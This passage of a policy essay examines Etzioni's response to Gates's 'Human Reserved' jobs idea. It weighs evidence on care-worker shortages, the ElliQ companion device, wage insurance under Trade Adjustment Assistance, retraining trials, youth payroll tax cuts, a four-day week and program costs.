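This leaves out the value of the worker's free time, but it shows why Etzioni's complaint about price isn't conclusive. If someone can't find other work, which is the condition Gates sets, protecting the job can make sense even though customers pay more. But a reserved job protects everyone who holds it. It would keep a 25-year-old in work that a machine does for a third of the cost, as well as the 55-year-old who has no other prospects.

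A 1960 agreement on the West Coast docks addressed this problem by protecting the workers instead of the jobs. The dockworkers' union let employers bring in new machinery. In return, employers paid into a fund that guaranteed earnings for fully registered dockworkers and helped older ones retire early. The jobs could then disappear as people left. A similar agreement would suit Gates's construction worker better than a permanent ban on robots, but it would not help people who had hoped to be hired later. In AI-exposed occupations, those are the young people who are already losing out.

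### Etzioni's figures on care workers

Etzioni has no such objection to reserving personal work, but he worries that Human Reserved "assumes there's a human being available". He supports this with three figures, all correct but needing some explanation.

Etzioni says home health and personal care aides earn a median of $34,900 a year. That is the May 2024 figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides*, and it equals a year of full-time work at the median wage of $16.78 an hour. But many aides work fewer hours. According to *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025), a report from PHI, which does research and advocacy on care jobs, 46% of home care workers are part-time. PHI puts median annual earnings at just under $26,000 for all direct care workers, a group that also includes nursing assistants. The typical aide therefore probably earns much less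 than Etzioni says, which strengthens his argument. *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* on Wagedex, a site that republishes government pay data, gives a newer median of about $36,000.

His second figure is roughly 765,000 openings a year through 2034. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts an opening when an occupation adds a job or when someone who retires or changes occupation has to be replaced. The bureau published new projections the day after Gates's essay. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) gives the new figure for growth, and a care company's press release carried by Washington City Paper gives the one for openings. In the table, replacements are openings minus growth.

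| Home health and personal care aides | 2024–34 projection | 2025–35 projection |
|---|---|---|
| New jobs over the decade | 739,800 | 847,300 |
| New jobs per year | about 74,000 | about 85,000 |
| Openings per year | 765,800 | 760,500 |
| Replacements per year | about 692,000 | about 676,000 |
| Replacements as a share of openings | 90% | 89% |

Nine in ten openings for aides are to replace someone. On the older projection, about 15% of aides would leave the occupation each year, not counting those who move to another agency for an extra dollar an hour. These figures support Etzioni's remark that at this wage the jobs "keep coming open."

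But the number doesn't show "a market with no spare people", because an opening in these projections is a job the bureau expects somebody to fill. The bureau says it doesn't project an overall labor shortage or surplus, because it assumes full employment and ties the number of jobs to the number of workers. It also assumes that technology will advance about as fast as in the past, and warns that its methods are unlikely to work if technology advances much faster, which Gates expects it to do.

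Recent growth in the home care workforce suggests that it is possible to find more workers. PHI's figures show the workforce more than doubling, from about 1.4 million in 2014 to nearly 3.2 million in 2024, while the median hourly wage rose 28% after inflation, from $13.07 to $16.77. Some of the added workers were presumably already caring for relatives unpaid. PHI estimates that at least 1.5 million home care workers are in Medicaid programs that let clients choose their own aide, often a relative.

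The share of people who get paid care is better evidence of a shortage than the count of openings. *Care for America*, an article on immigrants and care, reports that only 13–32% of people who need help at home get any paid care. Some of the others prefer care from family, but hardly all of them. PHI also finds that direct care pays less than competing jobs with similar or lower entry requirements in every state. Employers that pay less than their competitors and can't recruit lack money as much as workers.

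Etzioni might also have mentioned the aging population. PHI expects the number of Americans aged 85 and over to rise from 6.5 million in 2022 to 17.5 million in 2060. There are now 31 adults aged 18 to 64 for each person in that age group, and by 2060 there will be 12. Higher pay can draw workers from other jobs, but it can't change that ratio.

The third figure, that a third of home care aides are immigrants, is also correct. PHI puts it at 33%, compared with 18% of the whole labor force. But 19% of aides are naturalized citizens, who are not generally at risk of deportation. The other 14%, perhaps 440,000 people, include permanent residents, refugees and people with no legal status. Enforcement can also affect the supply of aides without deporting them, by frightening legal workers whose relatives lack legal status or by reducing the number of new arrivals in an occupation that has to replace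 so many people every year.

Past immigration enforcement seems to have affected care. Abdulmohsen Almuhaisen, Catalina Amuedo-Dorantes and Delia Furtado studied Secure Communities, a program that linked local police to federal immigration authorities. They found that it made Americans aged 65 and over about 7% more likely to live in an institution such as a nursing home, apparently because help at home became harder to get. PHI's *Restore, Support, Defend* (2026) describes aides now facing Medicaid cuts and weaker labor protections at the same time as stricter immigration rules.

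### Who gets an aide when there are too few

In a hypothetical town, 100 families each want one aide for the same hours. Twenty families can pay up to $40 an hour, thirty up to $26, and fifty up to $18. At $18 an hour, 40 people would work as aides, and each extra dollar in hourly pay attracts five more.

At a wage of $18, all 100 families want an aide, but only 40 can get one. Families who can afford it offer more, and the wage rises to $20. At that wage there are 50 aides and 50 families who can still pay, so the other 50 families go without. The table shows how some changes would affect this outcome.

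| Situation | Hourly pay | Families with an aide | Public cost for each hour of care across the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families pay for themselves | $20 | The richest 50 | none |
| 15 aides leave the country | $23 | The richest 50 | none |
| Government pays whatever families can't | $30 | All 100 | $720 |
| The same, after 40 people displaced by AI become willing to be aides | $22 | All 100 | $200 |

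Now suppose a company offers a robot that can do the whole job for $8 an hour. The fifty poorer families could use it unless a rule reserved the job for people, which would leave them with no care. In this town, Etzioni is right that such a rule "reserves care for the families who can outbid everyone else".

But no machine on sale can yet do all of an aide's work, so a ban today would not deprive poorer families of anything they could otherwise have. They lack an aide because they can't pay for one. Reserving the job for people would make these families worse off only once robots could do it, and by then, if Gates is right, AI would have put many other people out of work. Some of them might become aides. In the last row, where 40 more people are willing to do the job, the subsidy needed to cover every family falls by almost three-quarters. Etzioni's own plan also depends on displaced workers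 moving into care. It's hard to believe both that AI will leave many people without jobs and that nobody will be free to look after the old.

Etzioni's picture of families bidding against each other also leaves out the largest buyer, Medicaid. PHI reports that Medicaid pays for 68% of the $312.9 billion the country spends each year on care in homes and communities, while people pay 9% out of pocket. The private share could be somewhat higher, since official counts of aides miss many whom families hire informally. States set the rates Medicaid pays agencies, so an agency that depends on Medicaid often can't match a private client who offers an aide $23 an hour. As a result, Medicaid clients wait longer for an aide, or a scheduled aide doesn't come.

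Etzioni's point about privilege is therefore partly right. He writes that the people who cared for Gates's father were there "because someone could pay them to be there". Most people who get home care depend on the government to pay for it, and very few could have someone there day and night. Whether they get an aide depends mainly on how much legislatures will spend, with or without Human Reserved.

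### From the WIRED article to higher pay

Etzioni has favored paying care workers more since his 2017 WIRED article, *Workers Displaced by Automation Should Try a New Job: Caregiver*. Raising wages enough to attract displaced workers would be expensive. Someone who lost a $60,000 job and became an aide would earn about 42% less, even working full-time, and the pay top-ups Etzioni now proposes would close only part of that gap.

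The job is easy to train for, since aides typically need only a high school diploma and brief on-the-job training. Gates questions whether his 55-year-old construction worker would find it fulfilling. Age alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since PHI finds that 37% of home care workers are already 55 or over, compared with 23% of the labor force. But 85% of home care workers are women, and most construction workers are men. Aides also lift people in and out of bed, so the job is a poor fit for someone leaving construction with a bad back.

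Higher pay would help most by persuading existing aides to stay. Candace Howes found that as San Francisco County nearly doubled home care wages, the share of new aides still working there a year later rose from 39% to 74%. The county also added health insurance, which accounted for part of the increase. If better pay cut the share of aides leaving the occupation each year from 15% to 10% nationally, employers would need about 220,000 fewer recruits a year. That is roughly three times the number of new jobs the occupation was expected to add annually.

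Krista Ruffini found something similar in nursing homes after increases in the minimum wage. Low-paid staff earned more and stayed longer, inspectors found fewer violations, and fewer residents died. But the homes protected their profits by attracting residents who could pay more and charging them higher prices. This gave an advantage to people with money, which is what Etzioni says Human Reserved would do. Avoiding it would require public money to rise along with wages.

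Bringing aides' median pay up to the $49,500 median for all occupations would take about $7 more an hour. PHI's earnings figures suggest that a typical care worker works around 1,500 hours a year. For 4.3 million aides, the raise would then cost around $49 billion a year, including the employer's payroll tax, before hiring anyone new. Returning to slower write-offs for equipment, one of the ways to tax labor and capital more equally, would raise about $47 billion a year. The raise alone would use all of that, and Etzioni wants to spend the proceeds on retraining and pay top-ups. The government would recover some of the money by spending less on public assistance, which nearly half of direct care workers now rely on, but Etzioni has promised more than that tax change could pay for.

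### ElliQ and the hours without an aide

Etzioni's alternative also includes using machines when no aide is there. His example is ElliQ, a tabletop device made by Intuition Robotics, with a screen and a small moving head that looks a bit like a lamp. It starts conversations, gives reminders and suggests exercises. Etzioni says in the column that he sits on the company's board, so he has an interest in its success. He writes that he joined because the machine extends a caregiver's reach instead of replacing the caregiver.

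He describes Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old who lives alone on the coast of Washington state and whom The New York Times wrote about in February. ElliQ talks to her about eight times a day and encourages her to drink water and keep moving. She told her doctor she never wanted to live anywhere else. Her story illustrates well what the device is for, but one satisfied user isn't enough to show whether it keeps people healthier or out of nursing homes.

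New York State's Office for the Aging, which has given ElliQ devices to hundreds of residents, announced in 2023 that users' loneliness had fallen by 95%. But the agency had chosen the device itself and had no comparison group, and people who dislike talking to a machine are unlikely to accept one or keep it. A 2024 journal article, *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, also reports encouraging results, but the company's chief executive co-wrote it. None of these results comes from a randomized trial, so they can't show how many users would have felt less lonely without the device, or with a weekly phone call instead.

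Independent researchers have tested other companion robots more carefully, mostly in care homes. Marian Banks and colleagues found in 2008 that weekly visits from a robot dog reduced loneliness about as much as visits from a real one, though only 38 people took part. Hayley Robinson and colleagues ran a trial with 40 residents in New Zealand in 2013, and loneliness fell among those who spent time with PARO, a robotic seal that responds to touch.

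In the largest of these trials, Wendy Moyle and colleagues gave 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes either PARO, the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or their usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working robot more than the switched-off one, but it was no better at improving their mood or reducing agitation. Part of the benefit of a companion robot may come from having something soft to hold, which a talking lamp doesn't provide.

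Research on AI that holds conversations is newer and gives more reason for caution. Gates cites a Stanford and Carnegie Mellon study of over 1,100 users of AI companions. People with fewer social contacts were more likely to turn to a chatbot for company, and those who used it more intensively and more personally felt worse. This doesn't prove that the chatbot did the harm, since unhappy people may use companions more. Most of the users were also not old people with a device designed for them. Still, the study is a reason to ask how much human contact people have after they get ElliQ, as well as whether they enjoy its company.

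Robots do not always save care staff work. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and had less trouble keeping staff, which is what Etzioni would hope for. The anthropologist James Wright, who spent months in a Japanese care home that was trying out robots, saw staff spend time moving, cleaning and supervising them, and some of the robots ended up stored in a cupboard.

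ElliQ has no arms, so it can't bathe or dress anyone, help them to the toilet, cook a meal or pick them up after a fall. Those tasks take up much of an aide's day. It can help with reminders, appointments and company, so it suits somebody like Worrell, who can look after herself for most of the day, far better than somebody who needs help getting out of bed. It also works by talking, which may be hard for people who have trouble saying what they need, as Gates's father did. PHI reports that more than a third of people in long-term care have some form of dementia.

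Etzioni presents the device as an alternative to Gates's rule and tells him not to "fence AI out of the room", but the rule would only stop AI from replacing certain workers, who could still use it. Gates also writes that AI might be the only contact with the outside world for isolated old people and those who can't move around easily, and that this would still be better than nothing. Etzioni agrees, though Gates worries more about what people lose when their main company is a machine that never gets annoyed.

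Etzioni's condition is to "fund enough aides to cover the hours that need a person" and give the machine the rest. States may find it easier to provide the machines than to fund the aides. The July 2025 law that made the write-off for robots permanent also cut federal Medicaid spending, and PHI expects the law to reduce money for home care. A state short of money could hand out the devices, count the hours that need a person as covered, and not hire the aides.

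## Retraining and topping up pay

Etzioni would spend the proceeds of equal taxation on retraining and on "topping up the pay of workers who land in lower-paying jobs". In his GeekWire column he calls this "a better answer than a protected job title". Economists call the top-up wage insurance, and for two decades the United States offered it to older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. The evidence for wage insurance is better than for most retraining, but it only helps people who have already had a job, and the Stanford payroll data suggest that the main problem so far is finding a first job.

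### How the trade program worked

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) began in 1962 and is the longest-running American attempt to help workers displaced by one particular cause, according to Equitable Growth (2026). Labor Department investigators decided whether foreign competition had caused a plant's layoffs. If it had, everyone who lost a job there in a set period could get paid training and up to three years of extended unemployment benefits.

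From 2002, older workers could choose wage insurance instead. State of Michigan's *Re-employment Trade Adjustment Assistance (RTAA)* describes it as being for people aged 50 or older "for whom retraining may not be appropriate". In the version that ran from 2009, the government paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one:

Top-up = ½ × (old pay − new pay)

The payments could last two years and total no more than $10,000, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. (Both limits were slightly higher until 2011.)

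A 53-year-old whose pay dropped from $48,000 to $36,000 would get half the $12,000 gap, which is $6,000 a year or $500 a month. The payments would reach the $10,000 cap after 20 months, so the worker would have $42,000 in the first year and $40,000 in the second. The two-year eligibility period started when the worker found a job or when ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, usually after 26 weeks, whichever came first. If the same worker took a year to find the $36,000 job, only 18 months would be left, and the payments would total $9,000.

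The formula makes a low-paid job more attractive, but it also gives the worker less reason to wait for a better-paid one. If the worker found a job paying $40,000, the top-up would fall to $4,000, so the extra $4,000 in pay would leave the worker only $2,000 better off while the payments lasted.

These limits would serve many AI-exposed workers poorly. A software developer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $70,000 would get nothing, because the new job pays too much to qualify. Someone who left a $60,000 office job to become a care aide at $34,900, the move Etzioni has recommended since 2017, would reach the cap in under ten months.

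The program's legal authority ended on July 1, 2022, so the U.S. Department of Labor can't accept new petitions. Workers it had already certified may still qualify if they lost their jobs by June 30 of that year. The department used to certify over 100,000 workers a year, but only 6,886 people took part in fiscal 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program* (2025). A bill to revive the program has been in the House Ways and Means Committee since March 4, 2026, and LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) shows 29 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans.

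### What wage insurance did for workers over 50

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit to test the program. They followed 76,500 people who had lost jobs at about 1,000 firms. Only those over 50 could get wage insurance, but people just above and just below that age were otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference in outcomes at 50 is probably an effect of eligibility.

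Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To account for this, the economists looked at workers whose petitions the Labor Department had rejected. These workers faced the same disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance, so the economists could subtract any jump at 50 in this group.

Eligibility for the top-ups raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect had faded to zero after four. Total earnings over those four years rose by more than $18,000, or 26%, not counting the top-ups. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), the economists' summary for the New York Fed, attributes most of the gain to people returning to work sooner. Their first spell without a job was about three months shorter.

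The economists found no sign that wage insurance led people to settle for worse jobs. They earned no less when they went back to work, perhaps because employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for longer, so going back early made up for being less choosy. But wage insurance didn't move people into growing industries, which its early supporters had hoped it would do. It also didn't raise the share who ever found work again, which was about 80% with or without it.

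For the government it more than paid for itself. Top-ups came to about $2,970 per eligible worker and administration to $149, while lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts saved $10,818. This is a remarkable result for a program of this kind, so it is worth checking how far the numbers could fall before it failed:

- The three-month estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about three weeks to five months. The economists' own model of job search predicts only about half the effect. If the savings were half as large, they would be about $5,400, still well above the cost of $3,119.
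- Slightly more than half the savings came from unemployment benefits, which lasted unusually long under TAA. Somebody with ordinary benefits might have used them up already, so an earlier return to work would save less. Without any of those savings, the extra tax would still cover the cost.
- If both problems applied at once, wage insurance would have a small net cost.

So the program would probably be cheap even if it didn't pay for itself. But some of the savings would go to the states, which pay for ordinary unemployment benefits, while the federal government would presumably pay for the top-ups.

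A national version could have different effects. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for this program, and employers didn't know which applicants were. If most displaced workers got a top-up, employers could offer lower wages and let the government make up half the difference. Subsidized workers might also take vacancies that other people would have filled.

Other countries had less success. Canada tested a more generous subsidy, 75% of the gap for two years, in a randomized trial and found modest effects. But participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few did. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than that.

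### Whether retraining works

Solon and the former Republican senator Gramm argue that past federal efforts to move people into new jobs did little for them. Randomized trials largely support this for general training, but training tied to a particular industry has done much better.

The main federal job training program of the 1980s and 1990s operated under the Job Training Partnership Act, and researchers randomly assigned about 20,000 applicants to be offered its services or not. Researchers began a similar test of its successor, under the Workforce Investment Act, in 2011. The research organization MDRC later tested WorkAdvance, in which four local providers trained people for fields such as information technology, health care and manufacturing. Year Up gives young people about six months of classes followed by a six-month internship at a company.

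| Program | Who enrolled | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Job Training Partnership Act | Low-income adults, and young people who had left school | Up about 10% for women and 5% for men over 30 months; no clear gain for the young |
| Workforce Investment Act | Adults and displaced workers at 28 local agencies | No detectable gain over 30 months from adding training money to help with job search |
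| WorkAdvance | Low-income adults who passed a screening | Up 14% in the second year |
| Year Up | 18-to-24-year-olds with a high school credential | Up 53% about a year and a half after enrolling |

The Workforce Investment Act result is slightly weaker evidence against training than it appears, because many people in the comparison group found training elsewhere. The trial therefore measured the effect of federal money for training rather than the effect of training itself.

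Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed the trials of industry-based programs in 2022 and found earnings gains ranging from a little over a tenth to more than a third. The gains came mostly from getting people into better-paid industries and occupations, and less from getting more of them into work. The programs choose industries that are hiring, teach skills that those employers recognize, and help with problems such as childcare. They also screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, so not everyone AI displaces can be expected to gain as much.

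There are two more reasons for caution. First, most people in these trials had been earning very little, so a $40,000 job was a large improvement. For a claims adjuster who used to earn $60,000, the same course would only limit the loss. Second, some of the best results came from training for computer support and financial operations, office work that language models now do well. In WorkAdvance, the largest gains were at Per Scholas, a New York provider that trained people as computer technicians. A course that had excellent results in 2013 may no longer lead to a job.

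The most relevant evidence on AI is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Benjamin Hyman, one of the wage insurance economists, and three co-authors. It compares people who trained through federal programs between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who got only job search help. Workers from AI-exposed occupations gained from training, though about 25% less than others did. Those who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. The comparison isn't randomized, and most of the data predate ChatGPT, but the results give some reason to doubt the common advice to retrain for work with AI.

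### Programs for people displaced by AI

Proposals for retraining are easier to find than results. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills between March 2025 and March 2026, mainly to collect better data and support training, including pilots and evaluations. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Labor Department to use spare funds for rapid retraining of people who lose jobs to AI. Upjohn Institute's *Preparing workers for AI* covers a range of training proposals and calls for rigorous tests of whether they are worth their cost.

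Wage insurance has support from people who otherwise disagree about AI. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, recommends designing and piloting it because it would be useful under several forecasts. Gadget Review's *OpenAI’s Plan to Save Your Job* reports that OpenAI wants wage insurance and cash payments to start automatically when displacement passes a set level. Robert Litan, who has proposed wage insurance since the 1980s, published a version with cost estimates this fall (*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*).

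If help were limited to people displaced by AI, someone would have to determine which job losses AI caused. TAA's investigators already struggled to separate the effects of foreign competition from those of automation, and identifying job losses caused by AI would be harder. An insurer that cuts its claims staff may have bought an AI system, lost customers, or both. Covering everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, would be simpler but would cost more.

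The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends improving unemployment insurance rather than building anything new. Sen. Ron Wyden of Oregon and three other Democrats introduced a bill on October 23 that would set national minimum benefits, cover more kinds of workers and add support for AI retraining. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. That extension would not take effect now because unemployment is at 4%.

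### The graduate whom nobody hired

Wage insurance would pay nothing to a 22-year-old who has never had a full-time job, because the formula counts their old pay as zero and leaves no gap to make up. Lowering the age limit from 50 wouldn't change that. Unemployment insurance generally requires past earnings too, and the federal tax credit for low-paid workers excludes most people under 25 who have no children.

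Etzioni's plan would have suited an earlier kind of automation better. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened when telephone companies replaced their operators with automatic switching. Women already working as operators suffered, while those who came of age later went into other occupations. The Stanford data show the reverse pattern. Wage insurance would suit older workers if AI reached them, and it would suit Gates's 55-year-old construction worker now. But it does very little about the harm Etzioni says is already happening.

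A top-up could work for people with no earlier wage if the government used a fixed benchmark. Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project did this for single parents on welfare, paying half the gap between their earnings and a set amount if they found full-time work within a year. Hyman and colleagues note that the project had very similar effects to the American program and also paid for itself. With a benchmark of $50,000, a graduate in a $36,000 job would get $7,000 a year. That would help with the rent, but it wouldn't get the graduate into the career that AI has made harder to enter.

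Year Up comes closer. Its graduates still earned thousands of dollars a year more than the comparison group several years later, and it places young people in companies that might not otherwise consider them. It cost about $28,000 a person, and employers paid more than half for the interns. They would probably not pay as much for interns whose work a model can do.

Training also doesn't create openings. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested this in France by giving intensive job search help to young, educated unemployed people and varying the share who got it by area. Those who got the help found stable jobs sooner, but partly by taking jobs that would have gone to those who didn't, and the gains soon disappeared. If AI has reduced the number of junior jobs, a better-trained graduate may get one that another graduate would have had.

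Making young people cheaper to hire deals with that problem more directly. In 2007 Sweden began cutting the payroll tax that employers paid on young workers, eventually lowering it from about 31% to 15%. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, and that much of the effect remained after the government ended the cut. Johan Egebark and Niklas Kaunitz found a smaller effect and thought the policy was inefficient because most of the money went to employers for people they would have hired anyway.

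An American version would fit Etzioni's principle because it would remove the payroll tax disadvantage for the workers he is most worried about. On a $40,000 starting salary, dropping the employer's 7.65% share would save $3,060 a year. That is about half the Swedish cut, so it might raise employment by about a percentage point. Covering the roughly 12 million workers aged 22 to 25 would cost around $37 billion a year.

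A subsidy for a whole age group also avoids singling out individual workers, which may put employers off. In an experiment in Dayton, Ohio, in the early 1980s, some welfare recipients got vouchers that employers could exchange for part of the worker's wages. Only about 13% of them found jobs, compared with 21% of those without vouchers, apparently because employers took the voucher as a warning about the applicant. A voucher for workers displaced by AI could have the same effect.

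Apprenticeships combine a job with training. The US evidence for them is encouraging, though it doesn't come from randomized trials. A 2012 study by Debbie Reed and colleagues in ten states found that six years after starting, apprentices earned about $6,600 a year more than similar people. Employers have some reason to want apprenticeships. Raikes (2026), a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, argues that companies letting AI absorb entry-level work are building up a "talent debt", because they will eventually run short of experienced staff. But each company can hope to hire people its competitors have trained. That is a good argument for subsidizing apprenticeships, though it doesn't show how large the subsidy should be.

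The government could also hire young people itself. Edwards (2026), an economist, suggests letting the unemployed choose a public job instead of benefits, starting with a larger AmeriCorps, the national service program. The jobs program in Casar's bill could do something similar. Edwards thinks the main obstacle to helping people through long unemployment is the cost of health insurance, but this matters less for people in their early twenties, who can usually stay on a parent's plan until they turn 26. Public jobs are one of the better options for this group because they add openings and don't require someone to have earned a wage before, provided the work teaches something later employers will value.

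### If there are fewer jobs to train for

Gates wants some of the revenue from his proposed tax to pay for retraining, but Axios reports that he expects AI to outperform people at so many kinds of work that retraining alone won't be enough. That follows if his forecast is right, because retraining depends on there being enough jobs that machines can't do for displaced workers to move into. Courses also take months or years, so the job a student trains for may be gone by the end.

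Wage insurance has an advantage over retraining because nobody has to predict which jobs will last, but it pays only people who find work. Both of Etzioni's measures assume that displaced workers can get another job, and that their problem is low pay or a lack of skills. His remedies therefore make sense only if he doesn't accept Gates's wider forecast.

Anil Gupta doubts that forecast, but in the article from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business he suggests a four-day week in case it comes true. He says the shorter week could absorb AI replacing 20% of human work, and that the country has already gone from six days to five.

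Ten people working five days do 50 days of work a week. If AI takes over ten of those days, the other 40 are enough for eight people working five days or ten working four. At $60,000 each, eight people cost $480,000 in wages and ten cost $600,000. If all ten stay, either the employer gives up the $120,000 it would have saved or each worker takes a 20% pay cut, to $48,000. Gupta doesn't say which he has in mind. Employers will probably not volunteer to give up the saving unless they are very short of staff.

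He mentions promising early results but names no trial. The largest study, by Wen Fan and colleagues in 2025, followed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations that cut hours without cutting pay. Burnout fell and job satisfaction rose. But the organizations had volunteered, and they spent weeks beforehand finding ways to fit the same work into less time. If employees manage that, no work is left for anyone else. These trials therefore provide some evidence that a four-day week is pleasant and practical, but almost none that it preserves jobs.

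Countries that shortened the work week to spread work around have had disappointing results. Jennifer Hunt found that when German unions won shorter hours in the 1980s and early 1990s, hourly pay rose to compensate and employment didn't grow. France cut its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, mostly without reducing monthly pay, and Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that the workers affected became more likely to lose their jobs. AI might make shorter hours easier to introduce, since higher productivity could pay for them. Dynan and colleagues describe a version of that as the most benign outcome, in which people earn more and many choose to work less.

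A four-day week would also cut everyone's hours by a fifth, while AI won't reduce everyone's work equally. It might take over nearly all of a call center's work and very little of a care aide's. A four-day week would then not help the call center's workers, and it would worsen the shortage of aides. Where the shorter week did leave work undone, though, employers would need to recruit, which would help the graduate more than retraining or wage insurance would.

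### Whether the money would be enough

Etzioni gives no figures, so any estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Cutting payroll tax would raise nothing, but returning to slower write-offs for equipment would bring in about $47 billion a year on average. The costs below follow from these assumptions:

- The number of people in work eventually falls by 6%, as in the most disruptive scenario from Dynan and colleagues. That is about 10.2 million people. It happens over either 30 years, as they assume, or ten, which is closer to Gates's timetable.
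- For each person who stops working for good, two others lose a job and take a worse one. Those two get the full $10,000 of wage insurance.
- A quarter of everyone displaced retrains, at $27,000 each. That was TAA's average spending per participant from 2009 to 2022, including extended unemployment benefits.
- Another 250,000 young people a year get a place like Year Up's, at $28,000, with no contribution from employers.

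| Annual cost | Job losses over 30 years | Job losses over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| People displaced each year | 1.0 million | 3.1 million |
| Wage insurance | $7 billion | $20 billion |
| Retraining | $7 billion | $21 billion |
| Places for young people | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Total | $21 billion | $48 billion |

The revenue would comfortably cover the slower case and almost exactly cover the faster one. If wage insurance saved as much as it did under TAA, money would be left over. Etzioni's program is affordable by this measure, even with a fairly generous amount for the young people his column leaves out.

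Slower write-offs raise the most money in the first few years, but the job losses may come later. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of recessions, when tax receipts also fall. If three years of job losses in the faster case came in a single year, wage insurance and retraining would cost over $120 billion that year.

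Raising care aides' pay to the national median would use all of the $47 billion. Cutting payroll tax for young workers instead would use most of it. If wages did shrink, Congress would also want the money to replace lost taxes on labor. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026) describes this risk.

Etzioni's plan includes no support for people who never find another job, so the table leaves out what would be the largest cost. After ten years of the faster case, there would be 10.2 million of these people. Supporting them at the Yale Budget Lab's two levels would cost $56 billion a year ($5,500 each) or about $430 billion a year ($42,000 each). The higher figure is nine times what the slower write-offs would raise.
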